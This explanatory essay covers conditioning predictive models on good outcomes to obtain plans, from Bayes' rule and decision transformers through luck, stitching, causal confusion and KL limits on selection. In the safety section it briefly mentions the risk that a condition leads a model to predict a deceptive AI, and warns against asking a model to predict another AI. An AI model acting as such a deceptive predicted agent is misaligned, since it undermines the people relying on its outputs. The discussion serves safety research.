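# Getting plans from predictive models by conditioning on good outcomes

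## What it means to ask a predictor for a plan

A predictive model is trained to give the probability of some data given other data, such as the next word of a document given the words so far, or a robot's next movement given its earlier ones. Its training rewards accurate prediction rather than good advice. A user can still get a plan from it indirectly, by assuming that a good outcome has happened and having the model predict what came before that outcome or what somebody wrote about it. This is an example of conditioning, which means restricting a model's predictions to the cases in which a stated condition is true.

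What the model would predict with no success condition is its base distribution. For a language model trained on internet text, that is roughly the mix of documents on the internet, with ordinary ones common and remarkable ones rare. Conditioning reweights this mix according to Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an earlier event A once a later event B is known:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

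*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with buried treasure. If we know that someone will discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. To use invented numbers, suppose one field in a hundred hides treasure. Tomorrow's newspaper has a 30% chance of reporting a find if the field has treasure, and a 0.1% chance of reporting one by mistake if it doesn't. The probability of treasure and a report is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, and the probability of a mistaken report is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The first is about 75% of the total, so a report raises the probability of treasure from 1% to about 75%. We can infer the past from the later report even though the report cannot affect the past.

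### Searching for a plan and assuming success

We can use the same arithmetic to get plans from a predictor. Suppose a baker wants to double the shop's sales within a year, and bakers in this position do one of three things. The figures are again invented.

| What the baker does | Share of all bakers (base distribution) | Chance that sales double | Share among bakers whose sales doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
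| Changes nothing | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Starts delivering to offices | 15% | 20% | 70% |
| Spends the savings on a second shop | 5% | 10% | 12% |

Deliveries contribute 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 to an overall chance of doubling of 0.043, hence the 70%.

One way to get a plan is to search for the action with the highest predicted score. Here that always gives office deliveries. The other way is to assume that sales doubled and sample what the baker probably did beforehand. That gives office deliveries seven times in ten, but almost one time in five the model describes a baker who changed nothing and whose sales doubled anyway. The samples still depend on each action's base probability, so a common action can appear even when it is the worst choice on the list. An action that no baker ever takes has a base probability of zero, so conditioning will never produce it, however well it would work.

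*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) describes conditions as sorting outcomes by likelihood rather than optimality. This limits how useful the method is, but it is also a large part of the case for its safety. If asked for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes someone going to a store to buy them. A system that searched for the highest possible count might instead arrive at the paperclip maximizer, the stock example in AI safety of a machine that turns everything within its reach into paperclips.

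How reassuring this is depends on how likely the condition is. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of success, so the shares in the last column add up to 100% (apart from rounding) whether one baker in 23 succeeds or one in a billion, and you can't tell from the sampled plan how rare success is. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* raises a related complaint in discussing Active Inference, a theory of how agents choose actions. It objects that if an agent picks a desired outcome and then conditions on it, the agent chooses its goal only by how desirable it is, regardless of whether it can achieve it.

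Researchers worked on planning by assuming success well before anyone tried it on language models, and called it "planning as inference". *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* describes the usual method. The agent defines a joint probability distribution over future states, actions, rewards and its own policy (its rule for choosing actions), assumes that total reward will be high, and works out which policy makes that assumption most plausible.

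Whether this amounts to real planning depends on how much chance affects the outcome. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of inference that are called planning. Planning in the strict sense finds the policy with the best average result across chance events. Ordinary conditioning sums over actions and chance events together and gives more weight to combinations that end in high reward, so a lucky accident counts in a plan's favour much as a good decision does. The paper concludes that the established kinds of inference are adequate for planning only where chance plays a small part, and in a bakery it plays a larger one.

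The mismatch is avoidable in principle. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats the whole policy as the unknown and weights each policy by its expected return. This averages out luck before the conditioning starts, so the most probable policies are also the best ones. But the method requires an estimate of each policy's expected return. A model that has only read about bakers can describe what they did and how it went, which is much less information than the method needs.

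### Three ways to apply a condition

The simplest way to condition a language model is to give it a prompt, which is text for it to continue. For the baker, the prompt might be the headline of a local newspaper article, "How a corner bakery doubled its sales in a year", and the continuation would then contain the plan. *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (Adam Jermyn, 2022) explains exactly how this is conditioning. A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some length, and a prompt fixes the tokens at certain positions. Many useful conditions don't just fix tokens at certain positions. For example, "The text never involves violence" applies to the whole sequence, and no prompt is equivalent to it.

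A second way is to label the training data with outcomes. The developer writes a rating or a final score in front of each record, trains the model on the labelled records, and later prompts it with a high label. Decision transformers, which predict actions from a target score, work like this.

The third way is to select by outcome, by filtering or by fine-tuning. Filtering means drawing many outputs and keeping those that meet the condition. It can impose any condition that someone can check, but it needs more draws the rarer success is. With the figures above, it takes about 23 draws to get one baker whose sales doubled. Jermyn gives the example of a text that begins with the factors of a very large number, which is easy to check but nearly impossible to find by sampling.

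Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower goal, builds the selection into the model. In the version that matters here, the developer rewards some outputs and also charges a penalty, the KL penalty, for straying from the original distribution. If training runs to its optimum, the new probability of a text x is proportional to

π(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where π is the original model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with the reward in the role of evidence. The evidence can be weak or strong. A reward that multiplies the odds of doubled sales by a hundred takes their probability from 4.3% to about 82%, and a large enough reward has the same effect as a prompt. The trouble is knowing which condition one has applied. Jermyn considers a reward for text that people rate as positive in sentiment. On one reading, it makes descriptions of people helping each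 other more common. On another it makes them rarer, since it implies a world with little social trust.

### Conditions on what someone would see

All of these methods share a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues explain with an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others about a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond from a vault and leaves a screen in front of the lens showing the diamond still in place, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there. A model trained on the footage therefore makes the same prediction in both cases.

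For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet, which is then scraped and filtered into training data. To predict that data well, the model has to represent both the camera and something of the world it records. But the model's inputs and outputs are only text, so a user can condition directly on what someone would see or write, and on facts only through observations that imply them. Hubinger and colleagues call these observation conditionals. This report uses the term observation conditions.

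In the baker example, the condition is that a newspaper printed an article about doubled sales. Most such articles are presumably true, though some come from bakers who exaggerate. We can make it more likely that sales did double by also conditioning on a second article, a tax record, or a web address showing that the text comes from the newspaper's site. But these are also observations, and somebody could have faked any of them.

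The model's inference from an observation also depends on the information it already has about the world. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on news that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information might infer that Hubinger moved home to be near family. A model with much more information, including that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, might infer an earthquake. When a reader asked how literally to take this description of backward inference, Hubinger and colleagues replied that it was a way to think about the model and that they did not expect to find such a procedure inside the network.

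They also tried an observation condition on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model announced a full solution and began to outline it. The condition had produced a claim of success, but nobody could tell from the text whether the solution was the best the model could have written.

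### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is an early fictional account of getting results by selecting on outcomes, and an early warning about it. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the pump is connected to a coin and the specified outcome is heads, the coin comes up heads. The reset can also be probabilistic. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. This is conditioning on the absence of a reset, but it changes what happens in the world, whereas conditioning a predictor only selects among predictions.

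In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user points it at her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that each fix rules out one bad outcome and leaves countless others, so no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher cares about. In a note added in 2024, he says his point was about how complex human values are, and was never that an advanced AI would fail to understand or predict them.

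The pump causes the explosion because it favours futures in which the mother is farther away, and distance doesn't measure whether she is alive. A pump set to accept any future in which she is outside within twenty minutes would usually return one of the most common such futures, which are rescues if fire crews rescue people more often than gas mains explode. Jose compares a conditioned language model to an outcome pump whose odds come from the world as it is now. If that comparison holds, the baker is fairly safe asking for doubled sales, but less safe asking for as much money in the till as possible. Another feature of Yudkowsky's pump also applies to conditioned models. If the specified outcome is too unlikely, the pump breaks down before producing it, because a fault in the device is more probable than the outcome.

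### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

The strategy of using language models this way developed in a series of online posts in the summer of 2022, many of them prompted or supervised by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Jose credits the strategy to a writer known as Janus. In *Training goals for large language models* (2022), Johannes Treutlein credits the main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and two others drew the discussion together in their 2023 paper.

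Proponents of this approach wanted the model to predict research that humans would write, above all on AI alignment. Jermyn (2022) proposed the most ambitious version in *Conditioning Generative Models*. The model receives observations of a world that banned research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spent 2% of its income on alignment, and kept this up for two thousand years. In the year 4000, its researchers publish a textbook with proofs, which other people and machines then check. The model's task is to write out the textbook.

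That requires a nearly perfect predictor, and Jermyn soon proposed a smaller request. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) asks for a prediction of what the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, will contain in five years. A user could also condition on researchers having spent more of those five years on the most important problems, or ask what the researchers wished they had done instead.

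A reader of Treutlein's post doubted that even the smaller request, for a textbook from the future, would work. The internet already contains people pretending to write from the future, and the model would most likely imitate them. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone would probably not produce such a textbook. Anyone can type a date into a prompt, so the date doesn't prove when the text was written. The hope was to train models that also take in reliably dated observations separate from the text.

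Hubinger and colleagues chose this indirect route to a capable AI for two reasons. First, prediction is a simple objective, so they thought training was more likely to produce a model that really pursues it than one that pursues a richer set of human goals. Second, users can steer a predictor towards very different goals, because it can predict agents pursuing any of them. They expected the method to reach human-level and slightly superhuman work, and considered it the safest known way of getting that from a language model. Whether the proposal works depends on who the predicted author is. Hubinger and colleagues strongly advise against asking a model to predict another AI, and Jermyn considers the main danger to be a condition that accidentally leads the model to predict a deceptive AI.

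## How return-conditioned models choose actions, and why luck misleads them

Researchers conditioned models on good outcomes in games and simulated robotics some years before the proposals to do so with language models. That setting is simpler, because a researcher can carry out the model's plan and count the score. Work there also exposed a fault that arises regardless of who wrote the plan, which is that a record of success shows what somebody did before a good outcome, even when the outcome was sometimes due to luck.

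### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the best-known model of this kind in *Decision Transformer* (2021). A decision transformer is the same type of network as a language model, but it learns from records of play instead of text. Each record covers one episode, a run from start to finish, and lists the states the player observed, the actions they took and the rewards that followed. The task, called offline reinforcement learning, is to learn to act well from a fixed collection of records without trying anything out.

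Before training, the researchers label every step of every episode with its return-to-go, the total reward still to come. If an episode paid 2, 0 and 3 points, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The model reads the episode as one long sequence,

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the action in the record at each step. In other words, it minimises

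−Σ log π(aₜ | earlier steps, Rₜ, sₜ)

where π is the model's probability for an action. (For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the training uses squared error instead.) This is ordinary supervised learning, and bad episodes are as useful to it as good ones. An episode that scored 5 is a correct demonstration of how to score 5, even if a good player scores 500.

When the model is running, nobody knows the future rewards, so the user supplies a target. The model predicts an action for that target, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target, just as in the labelled records. If the target was 5 and the first action earned 2 points, the remaining target is 3. This repeats until the episode ends. At each step, the model predicts what a player in the records did at this point, given that the player went on to collect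 the remaining target, and never compares actions by how well they work.

Chen and colleagues name upside-down reinforcement learning as a forerunner. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with it in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Reinforcement learning usually predicts rewards from actions, while the upside-down version takes the desired reward as input and outputs an action. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple form in which the network learns which action earned a given reward in a given state, and the user then sets the reward input to its maximum.

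### A shortest path from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a search for the shortest path through a network of 20 points, some of them joined by one-way links. The training data are 1,000 random walks, so none of the data come from anyone trying to reach the goal. Each step taken before reaching the goal subtracts one point, so the return-to-go is the number of steps left, with a minus sign. Asking for a high return therefore means asking for a short path.

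For example, suppose one random walk goes from A to B to C to the goal, and another goes from D to B to the goal. After relabelling, the first walk includes a move from B to C with two steps left, and the second includes a move from B to the goal with one step left. A model that starts at A, moves to B and then has a target of one remaining step will go straight to the goal, even though neither walk contains the path from A to B to the goal.

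Researchers call this stitching. In the experiment, the model's paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them combined pieces of different walks in new ways. The rest each followed part of a single walk in the data. Most of the success therefore came from conditioning, which finds good stretches in the random walks, and a smaller part came from the network's ability to generalise.

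A simpler network can perform about as well as the decision transformer. In *RvS* (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) gave the same kind of condition to a plain network with two hidden layers. They used a scale on which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On simulated running and walking tasks, the small network averaged 54.7 and the decision transformer 57.0. In mazes for a four-legged robot, the small network averaged 25.6 and the decision transformer 19.8.

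The choice of condition made a much larger difference. When Emmons and colleagues gave the small network the location of the goal instead of a target return, its average score in the mazes rose from 25.6 to 53.5. On the running and walking tasks, a model that imitated the best 10% of episodes, with no target, scored 56.2. That method closely resembles a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.

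### The arithmetic of conditioning on success

Since different networks give similar results, we can look at the conditioning on its own. Let p(a) be the share of records in which the player took action a in a given state, and p(success | a) the share of those that ended in success. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities with which the model chooses:

p(a | success) = p(a) × p(success | a) / p(success)

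A model conditioned on success multiplies each action's base probability by the probability of success after that action, divided by the average probability of success. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for a model with unlimited data, with the target return in place of success.

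Suppose two actions are equally common and succeed 90% and 10% of the time, so the overall success rate is 50%. Conditioning on success raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that samples its actions from the conditioned model therefore succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. This is well above 50%, but an agent that always took the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

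The result is worse if the poor action is popular. Suppose players took it in 90% of the records. The two products are then 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal, so the conditioned model chooses each action half the time. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but no further. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a version of this case to show that a better target isn't always available. An episode can only succeed or fail, so no target is higher than success.

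Conditioning helps in both cases, but it can do harm when the payoffs differ in size. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always pays 10, while another pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is therefore worth only 1 on average. If the user asks for 100, the highest return in the data, the model always gambles because the safe action never pays 100. This happens even if only one player in a thousand gambled. A target of 10 would produce the safe action every time, but to set it the user must already know that 10 is the best return anyone can get reliably.

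### Why more data does not help

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a gambling environment in which even a modest target fails. It has three actions, which appear equally often in the training records. One always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. The third is a higher-stakes gamble that also loses points on average.

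The best possible average is 1 point, so a user might sensibly ask for 1. All records of the safe action meet this condition, and so do half the records of the smaller gamble. The conditioned model therefore chooses the safe action two times in three and the smaller gamble one time in three. Its average result is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 points.

With more records, the model would only estimate these fractions more precisely. It correctly predicts that a third of the players who ended with 1 point gambled, but using that prediction as advice is a mistake. Selecting the episodes that ended with 1 point removes every episode in which the same gamble lost, so the gamble appears to always win. In an experiment on the sliding-tile game 2048, Paster and colleagues increased the training data from 5% of their records to all 5 million frames, and the return-conditioned model did no better.

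They also prove that a return-conditioned model reliably achieves a goal if and only if learning that the goal was achieved gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. The goal "the player chose the safe action" meets this condition, but "the player ended with 1 point" doesn't, because knowing the player got the point makes it more likely that a gamble paid off.

Many of the early tests could not have revealed the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance. When the same actions always lead to the same result, an agent can match a past score by repeating the actions that produced it.

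### How little chance is little enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on a return is close to optimal under three conditions:

- The target return is present in the data. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of episodes achieve it.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance that the reward or next state differs from the usual one is at most ε.
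- The target is consistent, so that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in a decision transformer.

For episodes of H steps with at most 1 point per step, the average return then falls short of the target by no more than

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε and the shortfall are both zero. If the user also sets the target to the best achievable return, and the data contain that return, the model acts optimally.

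The term 1/α makes rare targets risky. Suppose episodes last ten steps and something unusual happens once in a thousand steps. If one episode in ten reached the target, the formula limits the shortfall to 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one in a thousand reached it, the limit is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 points are available. When success is rare enough, even a small amount of luck can account for most of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with examples that the method itself has this weakness, and that a better proof could improve the formula only by a constant factor.

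Rare targets also cause trouble in deterministic environments, because the model needs whole successful episodes in its training data. In one of their examples, the probability that an episode of H steps is good enough to reveal the better first move is at most 10 to the power −H/2, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming, the traditional approach, needs only records of individual steps, because it estimates the value of each action from single steps and then combines the estimates.

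The same effect appeared in an experiment where a point moves around a plane. The central region gave positive reward, but the ring around it gave negative reward. The training data came from random walks, most of which spent longer in the ring than in the centre. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive score. When the researchers changed the reward so that it rose gradually towards the centre, the same models performed well.

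Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that return-conditioned models can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. Some stitching happened in the shortest-path experiment because the network generalised in a helpful way, but the training objective doesn't require it to. Suppose one bakery owner finds an excellent supplier but advertises badly, while another has a poor supplier but advertises well. If both fail, the data contains no successful example with both the good supplier and the good advertising. Dynamic programming can still combine the two, but a model that conditions on success has no successful example to learn from.

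### Removing luck from the condition

Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on an average return instead of the return that a single episode happened to get. Their method, ESPER, first sorts the episodes into groups. One network assigns the groups so that they help to predict the player's actions. A second network predicts what the environment will do next, and the first is penalised if the groups make those predictions more accurate. The groups therefore reflect how the player acted and not how lucky the player was. ESPER then calculates the average return of each group, labels every episode with its group's average and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels.

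In the gambling environment, a group might contain every episode in which the agent took the smaller gamble, whether it won or lost. The group's label is −2.5, so a target of 1 no longer selects any of those episodes.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a strong method that estimates the value of each action. A perfect average score in each task is 1.0.

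| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the training data came from a player who always put pieces there and won when the opponent failed to block. The paper reports the decision transformer's result inconsistently, with 0.8 in its table but a limit of 0.2, or about 60% wins, in its text. ESPER scores higher than both figures.

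ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that training its two networks against each other can be sensitive to the training settings. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER doesn't handle randomness in the rewards, and that it can mix up two quite different ways of playing if they have the same average return.

Dichotomy of Control replaces the target return with a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. The code may contain information about the player's future actions, but training penalises it for containing information about future rewards or states that the history and current action don't already provide. Formally, given the history and current action, z must have zero mutual information with the next reward and with the next state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another.

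In the example with payoffs of 10 and 100, the code can record that the player gambled but not that the player won. A separate network estimates the average return for each code, which is 1 for the gamble and 10 for the safe action. To act, the system samples many codes, picks the one with the highest estimate and takes the actions that go with it. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the agent's actual average return if the data reflect the real environment and training succeeds perfectly.

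Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on a simulated frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When random moves made up a small part of the training data, the method did about as well as the decision transformer. When random moves made up most of the data, it still performed reasonably well, while the decision transformer was barely better than plain imitation. The researchers say that their method doesn't solve stitching.

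Both remedies estimate how well a course of action does on average, a step the original method left out. This requires records of people who did the same thing and failed.

### What success conditioning optimises

Conditioning on success can still be a good way to choose actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that it never lowers the chance of success, provided that success is a yes-or-no outcome and is what the user really wants. In that case, it exactly solves a kind of problem that reinforcement learning researchers pose, which is to improve a policy as much as possible without moving too far from the original.

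The quantity that it maximises is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the original policy visits. An action's advantage is the difference between the chance of success after that action and the average chance in that state. The limit on movement uses the chi-squared divergence, which for a new policy π and an original policy π₀ is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a) × (π(a) / π₀(a) − 1)²

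The divergence divides by π₀(a), so giving a high probability to an action that was rare before increases it a lot. Dropping an action that was common increases it much less. Averaged over the states that occur in successful episodes, the divergence must not exceed the average of what Russo calls action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. In a given state, action-influence is the standard deviation of the different actions' success rates divided by their mean, with the result squared.

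We can check this on the two actions that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. Their mean success rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the action-influence is (0.4 / 0.5)² = 0.64. The chi-squared divergence between the new probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) and the old ones (0.5 each) is also 0.64. The success rate rose from 50% to 82%, a relative improvement of 64%. Russo proves that the corresponding three quantities are equal in every state.

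The remaining failure is that conditioning can change the policy too little. Suppose that two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After conditioning on success, their probabilities are 49.5% and 50.5%, and overall success rises from 50% to 50.005%. That is 1% of the improvement available from always taking the better action, even though enough data would show which action is better. This failure is easy to notice, because a developer can measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and a small move means little improvement.

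Russo calls the method conservative, and it is in the sense that it never changes the model's choices without raising the chance of success. But the size of the change depends on the data and can be very large. If one record in a thousand contains the gamble for 100 points, and success means getting 100, the divergence is 999 and the model switches to the gamble completely. The chance of getting 100 rises a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%. Somebody who cares only about getting 100 is better off, but the switch is a bad decision for somebody who would also like 10.

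So the theorem and the gambling examples agree once we ask whether success is what the user wants. Russo also gives a way to make success match what the user wants when payoffs vary, which is to scale the returns to between 0 and 1 and mark each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode worth 10 out of 100 then has a 10% chance of counting as a success. In the example, the safe action succeeds 10% of the time and the gamble 1%. If both actions were equally common, conditioning on success would choose the safe action with probability 10/11 and raise the average return from 5.5 to about 9.2. Conditioning on a return of exactly 100 would lower it to 1.

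Most users of these methods instead choose a threshold and count every return above it as a success. Russo tests this with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, but usually close to 0 or close to 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. A moderately high threshold singles out the reliable machine and works much better than the random marking. If the threshold is too high, the reliable machine hardly ever reaches it, while the erratic ones sometimes do. The conditioned policy then shifts toward the erratic machines and does worse than choosing at random.

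### Targets above anything in the data

A user who wants an excellent plan may ask for a return that nobody in the data achieved. Bayes' rule can't be applied here, because it would require dividing by a success probability of zero. The network still produces an action, but that action depends on how the network extends the patterns it has learned.

Chen and colleagues set targets above the best episode in their data for the Atari game Seaquest, and conclude that decision transformers can sometimes extrapolate. Emmons and colleagues found that returns followed targets less closely for a simulated walking robot, whose data came from one mediocre controller and one expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Across the whole range of targets, the model achieved only the two levels of performance in the data, because a higher target switched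 it from imitating one controller to imitating the other.

They therefore had to try several targets for each task to find a good one. This is a serious drawback in offline learning, which is meant to avoid trial runs, and they left it as an open problem. The drawback would be worse for a plan that somebody can carry out only once.

Later work has focused on the limits of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a chapter on decision transformers, calls stitching their "central limitation" and covers several variants designed to stitch better. One, QDT, replaces the recorded returns with estimates from dynamic programming. Another, Elastic DT, shortens the history the model uses so that it can continue well after a poor start.

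Selecting by success has become a standard part of training language models. Russo lists several examples, including sampling many answers and training the model on those with high rewards. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step, used this strategy to stabilise reinforcement learning. The luck problem is small in such cases. Each word a language model writes is simply added to the text so far. For a task like arithmetic, the finished text determines whether the answer is correct, so a solution that was right once will be right again.

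### Luck in written plans

When somebody has to carry out a plan, its text doesn't determine the outcome. A bakery's success depends on the neighbours, the price of flour and much else that happens after the plan is written. A language model that predicts the article "How a corner bakery doubled its sales in a year" therefore has the same problem as the decision transformer in the gambling environment. The article describes what the owner did, but conditioning on doubled sales selects partly for good luck.

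More impressive headlines select for more luck. In the bakery example of the previous section, opening a second shop gave a 10% chance of doubling sales, and delivering to offices gave a 20% chance. Suppose a second shop also has a 1% chance of multiplying sales by ten, while deliveries have only a 0.01% chance. If 5% of bakers open second shops, 15% start deliveries, and no others ever grow tenfold, then a baker in a headline about tenfold growth has a 97% chance of having opened a second shop. But a second shop is still the worse choice for a baker who wants to double sales, and 90% of bakers who open one won't reach that goal.

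Failures are also underrepresented in text, unlike in a complete set of game records. A decision transformer can learn from failed episodes in such records because every episode is included with its score. But bakers who lost their savings on a second shop rarely get an article about their methods. A model trained on text may therefore have too little information to work out the average result of opening a second shop, however carefully a user words the condition.

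The remedies from reinforcement learning still suggest how to prompt a model. ESPER conditions on the average result of everyone who played in a certain way. The equivalent is to prompt for a survey of all the bakers who opened a second shop, including those who failed. To write that survey, the model has to predict how well the plan usually works, which it doesn't have to do for a story in which the plan has already succeeded.

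### Conditioning on an action and taking it

Even a complete survey can mislead if the bakers in it knew something the reader doesn't. Suppose one town in ten is about to get a large office park. All the bakers in those towns hear about it and open second shops, and no other baker opens one. A second shop doubles sales 80% of the time with an office park nearby and 5% of the time without one. The survey will therefore show that 80% of second shops doubled sales. But a baker who reads it and opens a second shop in a town chosen at random has only a 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% chance of doubling sales.

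The first figure, p(success | action), comes from conditioning on the action. The second, p(success | do(action)), comes from intervening, which means taking the action regardless of the reasons that usually lead to it. They differ here because the office park affects both the decision to open a shop and whether it succeeds.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain what goes wrong when a predictive model treats its own choices as evidence about the world, an error they call a delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model without this knowledge can only pick a box at random. But in its data, the opened box always contained the prize, so once the model has picked, it predicts a prize with certainty, even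 though the correct probability is one half.

The error can build up over many steps. In one experiment, a model had five slot machines to choose from and records of an expert who knew which was best. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong machine.

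The model didn't learn from its losses because it treated its own choices as evidence, as if an expert had made them. An expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one, so each time the model picks a machine, the odds that this machine is the best are multiplied by six. A loss is only a third as likely on the best machine, so losing divides those odds by three. After the model chooses a machine and loses, the odds it gives that machine have therefore doubled. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's choices as interventions, the factor of six disappeared and a loss counted against the machine. In all three of those runs, the model ended up choosing mostly the best machine.

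Asking for a good outcome can cause the same delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action by the user, but the model treats the goal as information about the world. In the office park example, suppose the other bakers change nothing and double their sales 1% of the time. Conditioning on doubled sales then raises the probability of an office park from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), or about 90%. The model describes a baker opening a second shop, which makes sense in a town with an office park. But asking for doubled sales doesn't change the reader's town, and seven in eight readers who follow the plan will spend their savings without doubling their sales.

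In language models, the problem also affects text that the model has written itself. Once a model has written that the baker signed a lease on a second shop, it conditions on that sentence. If bakers in its training data usually had good reasons for signing leases, it will predict that this one did too. The later paragraphs then become more confident, although the model has received no new information. Ortega and colleagues warn that if such text ends up in the training data of later models, it will reinforce the original mistake.

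This matters less when more of the author's knowledge appears in the text. If the article mentions the office park, the reader can check whether there is one nearby, and conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small in domains where the observations are that informative. A user can help by asking for a plan that includes the circumstances in which the author chose it. A report of a randomised trial would be better still, because a coin toss decides which bakers open a second shop, so their private knowledge doesn't influence the choice.

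Training the problem away is harder. Ortega and colleagues' method lets the model choose at each step, then corrects it with the choice an expert would have made in the same position. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training. A collection of finished documents contains only what the experts did in the situations they were in, and learning to intervene correctly from such records alone was still an open problem when they wrote.

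## How hard a condition selects, and what it selects for

Conditioning a model on a tenfold rise in sales moves its predictions further from the base distribution than conditioning on a doubling. The probability of the condition sets an exact limit on how far they can move, so conditioning is a form of optimization whose strength we can measure.

### The limit that a condition sets

Let C be a condition with probability p under the base distribution, and let A be anything else that the model might predict. Cases in which A and C are both true can't be more common than cases in which A is true, so

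P(A | C) = P(A and C) / p ≤ P(A) / p

A condition of probability p therefore multiplies the probability of any other event by at most 1/p. In the bakery example, sales doubled for 4.3% of bakers, so conditioning on doubled sales makes any other event at most about 23 times as likely. If one baker in 10,000 commits tax fraud, at most about 23 in 10,000 of the successful ones did, even if fraud always doubles sales. If only one baker in a million meets the condition, the limit is a million times one in 10,000, which is more than 100%, so all the bakers who meet it could have committed fraud.

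We can also count the selection in bits, with one bit for each halving of the probability. One in 23 is about 4.5 bits, and one in a million is about 20. This count is a case of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a distribution P has moved from a distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every case that meets the condition by exactly 1/p, so the divergence is log(1/p).

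Only part of the selection affects the plan. If we apply the formula to the bakers' actions alone, the divergence is 1.3 bits. The other 3.2 bits come from selecting bakers who were lucky, given what they did.

### Quantilizers

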